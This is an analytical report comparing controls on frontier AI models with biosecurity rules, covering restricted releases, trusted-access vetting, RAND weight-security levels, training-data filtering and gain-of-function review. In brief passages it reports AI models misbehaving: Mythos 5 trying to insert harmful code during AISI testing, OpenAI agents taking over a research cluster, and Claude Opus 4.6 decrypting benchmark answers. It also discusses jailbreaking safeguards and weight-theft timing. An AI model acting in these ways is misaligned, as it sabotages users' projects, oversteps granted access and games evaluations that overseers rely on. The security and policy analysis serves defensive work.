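Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier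 models. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

In August Anthropic found another way to widen access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair, and customers cannot ask the model for anything else. Similarly, a public health laboratory sends a hospital a test result but keeps the pathogen.

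By November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone else could use the same model under the name Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than for Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so Fable's safeguards barely affected that work. Anthropic published cybersecurity test scores only for Mythos 5.2.

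### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had graded GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and customers who build products on OpenAI's models were to follow within days. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had been available only to selected organisations for two months before a public version of that class of model appeared. When GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI was already offering vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

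The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen this group through its Daybreak programme, which will give participants less restrictive safeguards. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 include a score for "GPT-6 Cyber", presumably OpenAI's version for vetted users.

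OpenAI put a model on general sale within days of grading it at the company's highest hazard level, and relied on safeguards to block access to the model's dangerous capabilities. A pathogen in the highest biosafety category would stay in a few specialised laboratories. OpenAI's approach makes sense only if the safeguards reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

### Trusted access for biology

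Companies took longer to offer biologists the same arrangement. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic cut these false blocks by about 85% in August and began giving vetted life scientists more access in September. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company set up the access programme with the US government. The 85% figure does not show whether the change also let more harmful requests through.

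In April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and in May it started a programme that sponsors vetted developers of pandemic defences. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to verify their identity and affiliation and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. For its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. Google DeepMind gives trusted researchers its latest models to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

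In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Dario Amodei notes that pharmaceutical companies have protocols for dangerous biological material and says "we can piggyback on those protocols". This would save AI companies from judging laboratories from scratch. But the protocols mainly govern what people do with physical material, and a laboratory with secure freezers may not know what its staff ask an AI model. The protocols are also little help with a respectable researcher who works only on a computer.

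In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. In its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government promised £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the same amounts in euros, apparently by mistake. OpenAI will provide its half as computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide its half as model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

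The Lab is a user of restricted models, and the announcement gives it no power to decide who else may use them. It will also depend on companies for its tools, as the Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright depended on Defra for money. This dependence would matter more if the Lab were ever asked to judge those companies.

### The two systems side by side

| | Select agents | Restricted AI models |
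|---|---|---|
| Who vets users | The government registers organisations, and the FBI checks individuals | The developer, sometimes with government involvement |
| Who can refuse | The government, with a process for review | The developer; the US government also did so in June 2026 |
| What is recorded | Who holds each agent, transfers, losses and releases | Requests and answers, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default |
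| Who inspects | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, sometimes unannounced | Mainly the developer, by monitoring use |
| How access ends | Suspension or revocation of registration | The developer switches it off, by its own decision or on government orders |

AI developers have some advantages over laboratory regulators. A developer can monitor every request to a model on its own computers, while a regulator that visits a laboratory once a year sees very little of the work. A developer can also end access within hours, as Anthropic did in June, whereas the government has to trust that a laboratory has destroyed its stocks. But users keep whatever they learned before losing access.

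Anthropic has weakened this advantage for some users. It has agreed to keep none of certain customers' data, and eligible members of its cybersecurity programme may keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement monitoring system is ready. Companies have good reasons to keep their code and its flaws private, but some of the people with access to the most dangerous capabilities may leave less of a record than ordinary customers do.

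Both systems are also designed mainly to stop malicious users, but a model can misbehave even when its user is trustworthy. AISI was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have found, and Mythos 5 still tried to slip harmful code into a public project while AISI was testing it. Vetted users therefore need suitable containment as well as good intentions. OpenAI's questions about an institution's controls begin to address this, and the select agent rules cover biosafety as well as security for the same reason.

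### General use and the missing quantity

Few people need access to anthrax, but Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people. They use it to write software, analyse documents and do office work, and requiring a licence for every user would heavily burden all of them in order to stop a few attackers. The companies therefore restrict particular requests and allow other uses of the model.

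That line is hard to draw even within cybersecurity. Anthropic understood that the technique behind the June order essentially asked the model to find and fix flaws in a piece of software. Defenders do this every day, but attackers can exploit the same flaws. Whether a request is defensive depends on who is asking and whose software it is, and the model usually cannot check either. Vetting users provides some of this information.

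In 2024 the select agent programme had 230 registered organisations and made 196 inspections, or about 0.85 per organisation. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Inspecting even 100,000 of them at the same rate would take about 85,000 inspections a year, which is hardly practical. But Glasswing had only about 200 members in June, slightly fewer than the select agent programme, so size was no obstacle to giving the least restricted models a similar system of outside vetting and inspection.

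Quantity is a more basic difference. A tonne of phosgene is more dangerous than a gram, so treaty officials can set a threshold and ignore smaller amounts. Anyone who obtains a model's weights has the whole model and can copy it. Pathogens pose a similar problem, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

A developer that hosts a model could limit each customer's use, which might slow an attacker who needs months of help. But the limit would also stop a hospital from checking all its software, while an attacker may need only one serious flaw. Ten million output tokens from Mythos 5.2, or roughly 15,000 pages of text, cost $400. There is no obvious token threshold between defensive and dangerous use comparable to the 30 tonnes that roughly separates an industrial plant from a research bench.

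### Is Fable a weakened strain?

Someone could reply that the public already receives dangerous organisms safely, as live vaccines. A vaccine strain descends from a harmful virus, but its makers have weakened it enough that clinics can give it to healthy children. On this view, Fable is like a vaccine strain derived from Mythos.

The comparison to vaccine strains fits only part of what developers do. A vaccine strain is weak because its genes have changed, so it stays weak no matter who handles it, apart from rare reversions like those of the oral polio vaccine. Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ mostly in the classifiers around Fable, which make Fable more like the original virus in a good safety cabinet. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of Fable users' data to find attempts to get past the safeguards, whereas a properly weakened strain would need much less monitoring.

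Safety training is closer to weakening a strain, but its effect is shallow. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, notes that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training can undo this change, which matters most when someone has the weights, as with a stolen or open-weight model.

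The closest equivalent to a vaccine strain would be a model that never learned the dangerous material. Developers can filter that material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge after training. The Forum warns that models may work out the missing knowledge from related facts, and that removed knowledge can sometimes be restored with modest effort. Filtering also removes useful biology, because vaccine research draws on much of the same knowledge as weapons research. The reply might become convincing if developers could show that the dangerous ability was gone, but in Fable's case it plainly is not, since Mythos users have it.

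### How well the safeguards hold

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model. It also says that every safeguard in the industry fails against narrower jailbreaks and that somebody will probably find a universal one eventually. It aims to make successful attacks narrow or expensive, and to detect them quickly.

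This is encouraging, but thousands of hours of testing is little compared with what a public product faces. If a hypothetical product had 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spent ten hours trying to defeat its safeguards, 1,000 people would spend 10,000 hours on it. Most would be less skilled than the professional testers, but they could share what worked.

Outside evidence is less favourable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that independent researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in the leading companies' safety controls. The Irish Times describes a July study from the University of Cambridge which found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, for propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering, although all the developers prohibit this. The article does not say which versions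 the militants used or how much the systems helped them, so it is stronger evidence that rules against misuse fail than that the newest safeguards fail.

In biology, nobody can directly measure whether the safeguards prevent the worst outcome. Laboratory trials are slow, and Steph Guerra of RAND told the newspaper that researchers cannot test the whole process because they cannot have somebody build a bioweapon. The companies can count what their filters block and how often testers get through, but they have to guess what a successful attacker would achieve.

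The Forum recommends several layers of safeguards that fail independently. User vetting is a useful layer because a trick that fools a classifier does not help an applicant fake a laboratory. Dropping the classifiers entirely for vetted users would be unwise, because someone might steal a vetted user's login details.

### Private gatekeepers

Restricted release gives a few companies considerable power over everyone else's security. Axios reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies with a powerful model may find flaws that competitors without it miss, and build products those competitors cannot match. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to the models they restrict, so they have a commercial interest in deciding who counts as trustworthy. Several of Glasswing's first partners were already among the world's largest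 technology companies. Countries can lose out as well. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing when Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic answers that the head start is temporary and that it is widening access as fast as it safely can. In June, it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have given attackers the model before defenders could prepare, and withholding it from everyone would have wasted the time defenders had. Anthropic chose to protect infrastructure and widely used software partly because this benefits people who never use the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and later offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which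 volunteers often maintain.

These are good reasons for restricting the model, and fairly good ones for putting Anthropic's chosen groups first, but they do not explain why Anthropic should do the choosing. The government could choose instead, but the June order shows that it can also act abruptly and without giving its reasons. Anthropic said then that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, which is roughly what the select agent programme provides for pathogens. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing, but in October it moved Glasswing's members into its own expanded verification programme.

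## Keeping model weights and dangerous training data from being copied

Anthropic can control who uses Claude Mythos only while nobody else has its weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without its classifiers, user checks and monitoring. Dangerous training data poses a similar problem, because anyone who has it can use it to train their own model. A biological laboratory would treat both the weights and the data as controlled stock, starting with an inventory.

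### When nothing goes missing

Laboratories that hold dangerous agents record what each vial contains, where it is and who took it out. Custody means an identifiable person is responsible for the material at all times, including while a courier carries it to another building. Staff periodically compare the record with the freezer. The system works because a stolen vial will be in the record but missing from the freezer. These checks can also turn up unrecorded vials, like the forgotten smallpox at NIH.

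Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a company could check its weights daily without learning that someone else had them too. The copy is exact, needs no cold storage and can reach another country within hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

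Biologists have a milder version of this problem. A thief can take a trace of a culture, too little for anyone to miss, and grow more from it. But the thief still has to carry the sample out of the lab, keep it alive and find somewhere to grow it, and might get caught at any of these steps.

Weights are also harder to lock away than vials because a commercial model has to run all day on servers that answer customers over the internet, while a virus can stay in a freezer for years between experiments.

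The custodian of a file therefore has to monitor who accesses it and what leaves the building. RAND recommends logging every sensitive action in a record that nobody can edit, and searching the company's network for stray copies. It also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, although many of the experts it consulted think decoys don't work.

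### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

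| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access limits, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, physical security keys, outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, narrow software interfaces, approval by two people, background checks |
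| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated hardware, physical limits on outgoing data, no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND's security levels are based on who might try to steal the model, whereas biosafety levels are based on the agent and the work done with it. RAND does not say which level a given model needs, so a developer has to judge separately how dangerous its model is and who would want to steal it.

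The largest change comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer simply read the weights. They may use reviewed software that returns only the model's answers, somewhat as a microbiologist handles a virus through the gloves of a sealed cabinet. They may run their own programs on the weights if a cap limits how much data comes out, and RAND suggests giving at most 100 people this access. Or they may work freely on a disconnected computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, for which RAND suggests a limit of 50 people. It also suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and a senior executive must be among those who approve a full copy.

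SL4 is based on the assumption that software defenses alone will fail against a state. The weights sit on separate machines, and cables or other hardware restrict how fast data can leave. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs only code checked in advance.

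The number of independent layers of defence doubles at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 would not have counted as independent, because they relied on a shared service.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND's numbers are therefore a rough summary of opinion, and nobody has tested them as a set.

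### What companies have done

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls when it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission is temporary. Employees' computers block unapproved software, and sensitive code gets extra review. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks, just above the 5% that RAND suggests for SL3.

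Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It called these limits preliminary and experimental, and did not give the rates. The work had an early benefit, because staff first had to find out where data was flowing. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

These controls look much like SL3 but cover fewer attackers, because ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as anyone who can use the systems that process the weights, or request access to them. Two-person approval still makes theft by such an insider harder.

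Outsiders know little about the levels companies have reached, and the two sources cited here give informed opinions rather than audit results. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, offers only an estimate, because companies do not state their levels publicly. The speaker also says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail even SL2. In *Bioinfohazards*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz describes a general consensus that a determined state could probably steal weights from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

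SL5 is still at an early stage. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to turn the level into requirements for data centres, but it is a first revision.

RAND's scale also ranks human attackers, but developers now have to protect weights from software already inside their networks as well, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's own research clusters. Physical security keys should help, since they require a physical touch that an agent can't provide.

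### How long a capped theft takes

Frontier models are very large files, which gives defenders an advantage if they can limit how fast data leaves their systems. Over a connection of a billion bits per second, copying a model with one terabyte (a trillion bytes) of weights would take 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

RAND gives two examples of caps on output for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. One limits a server to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte weight file would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. The other gives each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, so a single researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy the same file.

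A real thief would do better than this, because RAND would let as many as 50 accounts have a quota and an attacker might control several of them. A thief also doesn't need the whole file. A model can still work fairly well with its weights stored at lower precision, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

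| Way out | Full terabyte | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, one billion bits a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| One server limited to 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

Even in the worst case, the cap lengthens the theft from 13 minutes to two months, which gives the security team time to notice 50 accounts all using their full quota. The delay also makes the theft less valuable, because the model may be out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

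RAND's examples are not quite consistent. RAND also suggests keeping total yearly output below 1% of the size of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for this model, but a single researcher's quota is 12 gigabytes a year. If 50 accounts used their full quotas, the weights would have to take up more than 60 terabytes for total output to stay below 1%.

Serving customers is a bigger difficulty. At SL4 the cap applies to every connection, and RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights a year, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. If 100 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the model would send out 400 gigabytes daily and use up its yearly allowance in three hours. Ten data centres, each with its own copy and allowance, would take 30 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether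 caps were useful or would cripple legitimate use, and for a mass-market product the second group seems right.

SL3 avoids most of this problem because its cap on total output applies only to researchers' flexible access. For customers, RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can get answers and blocking suspicious patterns of use. An attacker with many accounts might still manage distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers to copy some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. A cap also doesn't help if a forgotten copy of the weights is on a less protected server, and RAND points out that the approach stops working if small models become dangerous.

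### Biosecurity Data Levels

Some biologists want to control training data, which developers need before they can produce any weights. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI tools for biology will probably keep learning patterns from large biological datasets. A developer without the right data should therefore find it harder to build a model with a dangerous ability.

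The proposal grew out of the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where scientists discussed the risks of recombining DNA. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent misuse of increasingly capable biological AI. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is one of the work's leaders.

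The plan has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the biosafety levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) assigns types of data to these levels according to how much training a model on them would be expected to contribute to worrying capabilities, and proposes stricter technical controls for riskier levels.

The select agent list is organized by organism, but two datasets about the same virus could belong on different data levels. Functional data records how changes to a virus's genome affect it, for instance whether it spreads more easily. A model can learn much more from this data than from a genome sequence alone about how to make a virus more dangerous. In 2012, two research groups published results showing that a few mutations could let bird flu pass between mammals. New results of that kind would presumably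 belong on a high data level.

Most data would stay open. Cognitive Revolution estimates that only about 1% would face extra restrictions, mainly data that connects a pathogen's sequence to its dangerous properties. Approved researchers could still use restricted data inside a "trusted research environment", where they send their program to the data and receive only the results. Pannu's example is OpenSAFELY, a British platform that lets researchers analyse the health records of about 95% of the UK population without seeing them. RAND recommends similar interfaces for model weights. In both cases, users can't copy the file because they never hold it.

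Pannu is mainly worried about small groups and individuals, because a state has little use for a weapon that would also infect its own people. She thinks even minor barriers would help against such attackers, since anyone can now download most of this data anonymously.

*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a summary of an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, mentions two ways to enforce the levels, conditions on NIH grants and a mandatory federal system. Grant conditions would reach many university laboratories quickly, but they would miss private companies without NIH money, as NIH's draft biosafety policy does. The mandatory system would have to cover those companies.

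The plan can do little about files that people have already downloaded. The smallpox genome, for example, is online. The plan therefore includes rules for new data, and it would probably do more good if governments adopted it before laboratories produce much more of the riskiest kind.

Restrictions could also do harm in an outbreak. In January 2020, a Chinese researcher published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus without asking the government's permission, and scientists elsewhere used it to start designing diagnostic tests. An approval process that took weeks would have delayed them. A sequence alone might be assigned a low restriction level, but vaccine designers most want functional data about a new virus, so the system would need a fast exception for emergencies.

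Lighter barriers, such as a registration form or a password, may stop a casual user but be only a small obstacle to a capable AI agent. Labenz cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6, when stuck on a benchmark question, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

### Training without the dangerous material

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for open-weight models, where nobody can monitor users or take the model back. They trained several language models from scratch, each with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data, and varied how strictly they filtered that data.

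The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms that an AI had collected from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then processed the rest and removed those it classified as being about risky biology. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged.

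O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

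The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant, so a filtered model, like a vaccine strain, stays fairly weak after other people obtain it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and one of them failed here even when that training used only harmless text from Wikipedia.

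There are several reasons for caution:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in front of the model, it answered well, and an agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding a method that suppresses knowledge after training blocked this, but no defence survived a combination of further training and supplied text.
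- Ten thousand steps is not many. Someone able to run a hundred could cheaply run thousands more. The researchers think good data would be the real obstacle, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.
- The models were small and weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the original test, and a frontier model might work out the missing facts for itself.
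- Filtering seems to remove facts much better than it removes behaviour. When other groups filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to help with biology but not to be rude.

Data is the weak point in the second of these, and the Biosecurity Data Levels would help restrict access to it. Filtering dangerous data out of a model's training set makes the model safer if attackers can't get that data either, but if they can download it freely, filtering mostly adds some work for them.

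Results from specialised biological models are similar. According to Cognitive Revolution, the teams behind Evo and ESM, two families of models trained on biological sequences, left out material such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept the abilities the teams wanted. Filtering is probably easier for these models than for a chatbot, because a genome is usually labelled with the name of its organism, while a dangerous idea can appear anywhere in ordinary text.

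Some frontier companies say they filter their training data too. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. The researchers also suggest a use for the first weakness on the list. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and let only trusted users connect it to a restricted database, keeping the knowledge under separate control.

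### Does software spread like knowledge?

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks regulators who try to control AI models are working on the wrong part of the problem. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, from early 2024, he argues that software is a form of knowledge, and that governments have never been good at stopping knowledge from spreading. As developers learn to do more with less computing power and hardware gets cheaper, many companies can soon build a model that only one could build before. His example is an open-weight model that Mistral released in late 2023, which matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from the year before at about a quarter of the size.

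Ball adds that people planning a biological attack will not obey rules about models. To stop them, a government would have to remove open models, scientific datasets and common programming tools from the internet, which he thinks would take something like China's national firewall. He would rather regulate physical bottlenecks. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders, governments could control equipment exports, and automated laboratories could check who their clients are.

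Ball doubted that language models added much to what an attacker could find online, and cited a trial in which groups with and without a model produced equally workable plans. This part of his case has held up poorly, since by June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. His argument about diffusion does not depend on those doubts and has held up better.

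Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but RAND notes that a model's basic design is small enough for an engineer to remember and take elsewhere. A later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress finds that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people, and are far harder to contain than weights. A company can therefore protect its weights from theft for a long time, but it probably can't stop competitors from learning how to build a similar model.

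Some of those competitors will publish their weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated a gap of four months. If the gap is closer to that, even perfect security for the leading models would keep their abilities scarce for only about four months. Ball's critics can fairly reply that he is attacking compulsory rules for everyone, and that a company can secure its own weights without a firewall. But securing them protects the public only until somebody else releases a comparable model.

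### When a delay is worth having

A delay of four months or a year can still be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and maintainers need six months to repair the worst of them. If attackers get a comparable model after nine months, the repairs are finished with three months to spare. If they get one after four months, the software is exposed for two months, rather than the six it would have been with no delay. Project Glasswing relied on this reasoning, and its partners found that repairing flaws took longer than discovering them.

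The reasoning works well for software because a fixed flaw stays fixed, no matter how many people later get a powerful model. It also depends on defenders having the model during the delay, as Glasswing's partners did.

Biological defences take longer. Labenz recalls that researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's sequence. Pannu points out that this was possible only because of years of earlier work on a related virus, and that trials, approval and distribution took far longer. Four months is too short to produce a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen. It might be enough to introduce the DNA screening that Ball favours, if governments had already written the rules.

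Pannu and her colleagues treat delay as the first part of a broader strategy, followed by deterring attackers, detecting outbreaks early and defending people with measures such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Some of these can take years to put in place. If no defence is coming, a four-month lead only postpones the danger by four months. In that case, keeping the dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models would be worth more than guarding the weights of closed ones.

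## Making dangerous models on purpose in order to study them

Some safety researchers deliberately train a harmful tendency into a model to learn how it arises and what removes it. Virologists have argued about a similar practice, called gain-of-function research, since 2011, when two laboratories made a bird flu virus more contagious. Their debate has produced a rough way to calculate the risk and several attempts at a review process, both of which are useful for judging the AI research.

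### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu infected only about 600 people between 1997 and early 2013 and rarely spread between people. More than half of the known patients died, though some experts think this figure exaggerates how deadly the virus is. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. Each group altered it until it passed through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Fouchier said in 2011 that his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*.

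The US government's biosecurity advisers first recommended that the journals leave out the exact genetic changes, in case somebody used them to build a weapon. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the advisers then reversed themselves, and both papers appeared in 2012 with some revisions. Meanwhile, flu researchers had agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

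People still disagree about what the experiments achieved. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that health officials now prioritize wild viruses with similar changes when developing vaccines. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that changes found in a laboratory predict what will happen in nature, and says the work produced nothing new for protecting people against H5N1.

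### What American reviewers asked

In 2014, after accidents at CDC and other federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*). The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review framework.

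Under the 2017 framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed studies likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that could start a pandemic. It asked whether the original pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It also asked whether the laboratory could work safely and respond quickly to an accident, and whether the researchers would publish their results responsibly. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, trace the question about safer methods to the Nuremberg Code, which permits experiments that endanger human life only when the benefits are large enough and cannot be obtained more safely.

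Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It never saw the US-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which Reason argues it should have reviewed. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that funded the work, has maintained that the work did not meet the federal definition of gain-of-function research, according to TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research*. Whoever is right, the panel could review only what others sent to it, and the people responsible for sending experiments disagreed about which ones they had to send.

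In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order suspending federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, or recreating an extinct agent. It bars federal funding for research that is intended to produce one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious.

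Research that might produce such an outcome, but probably won't, goes to review. The lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for changing the experiment to avoid the dangerous result. A single independent federal body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable or 30 days in urgent cases. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

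The 2026 reviewers mainly ask whether the scientists can avoid making a dangerous virus, whereas the 2017 panel asked whether making one was worth it. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts worry that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The restrictions are planned to start in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

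The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. It instead sets up a government group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### The Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate

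Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported most research on dangerous organisms but wanted to stop experiments that create new pandemic threats. They based this on a calculation:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads × deaths if it spreads

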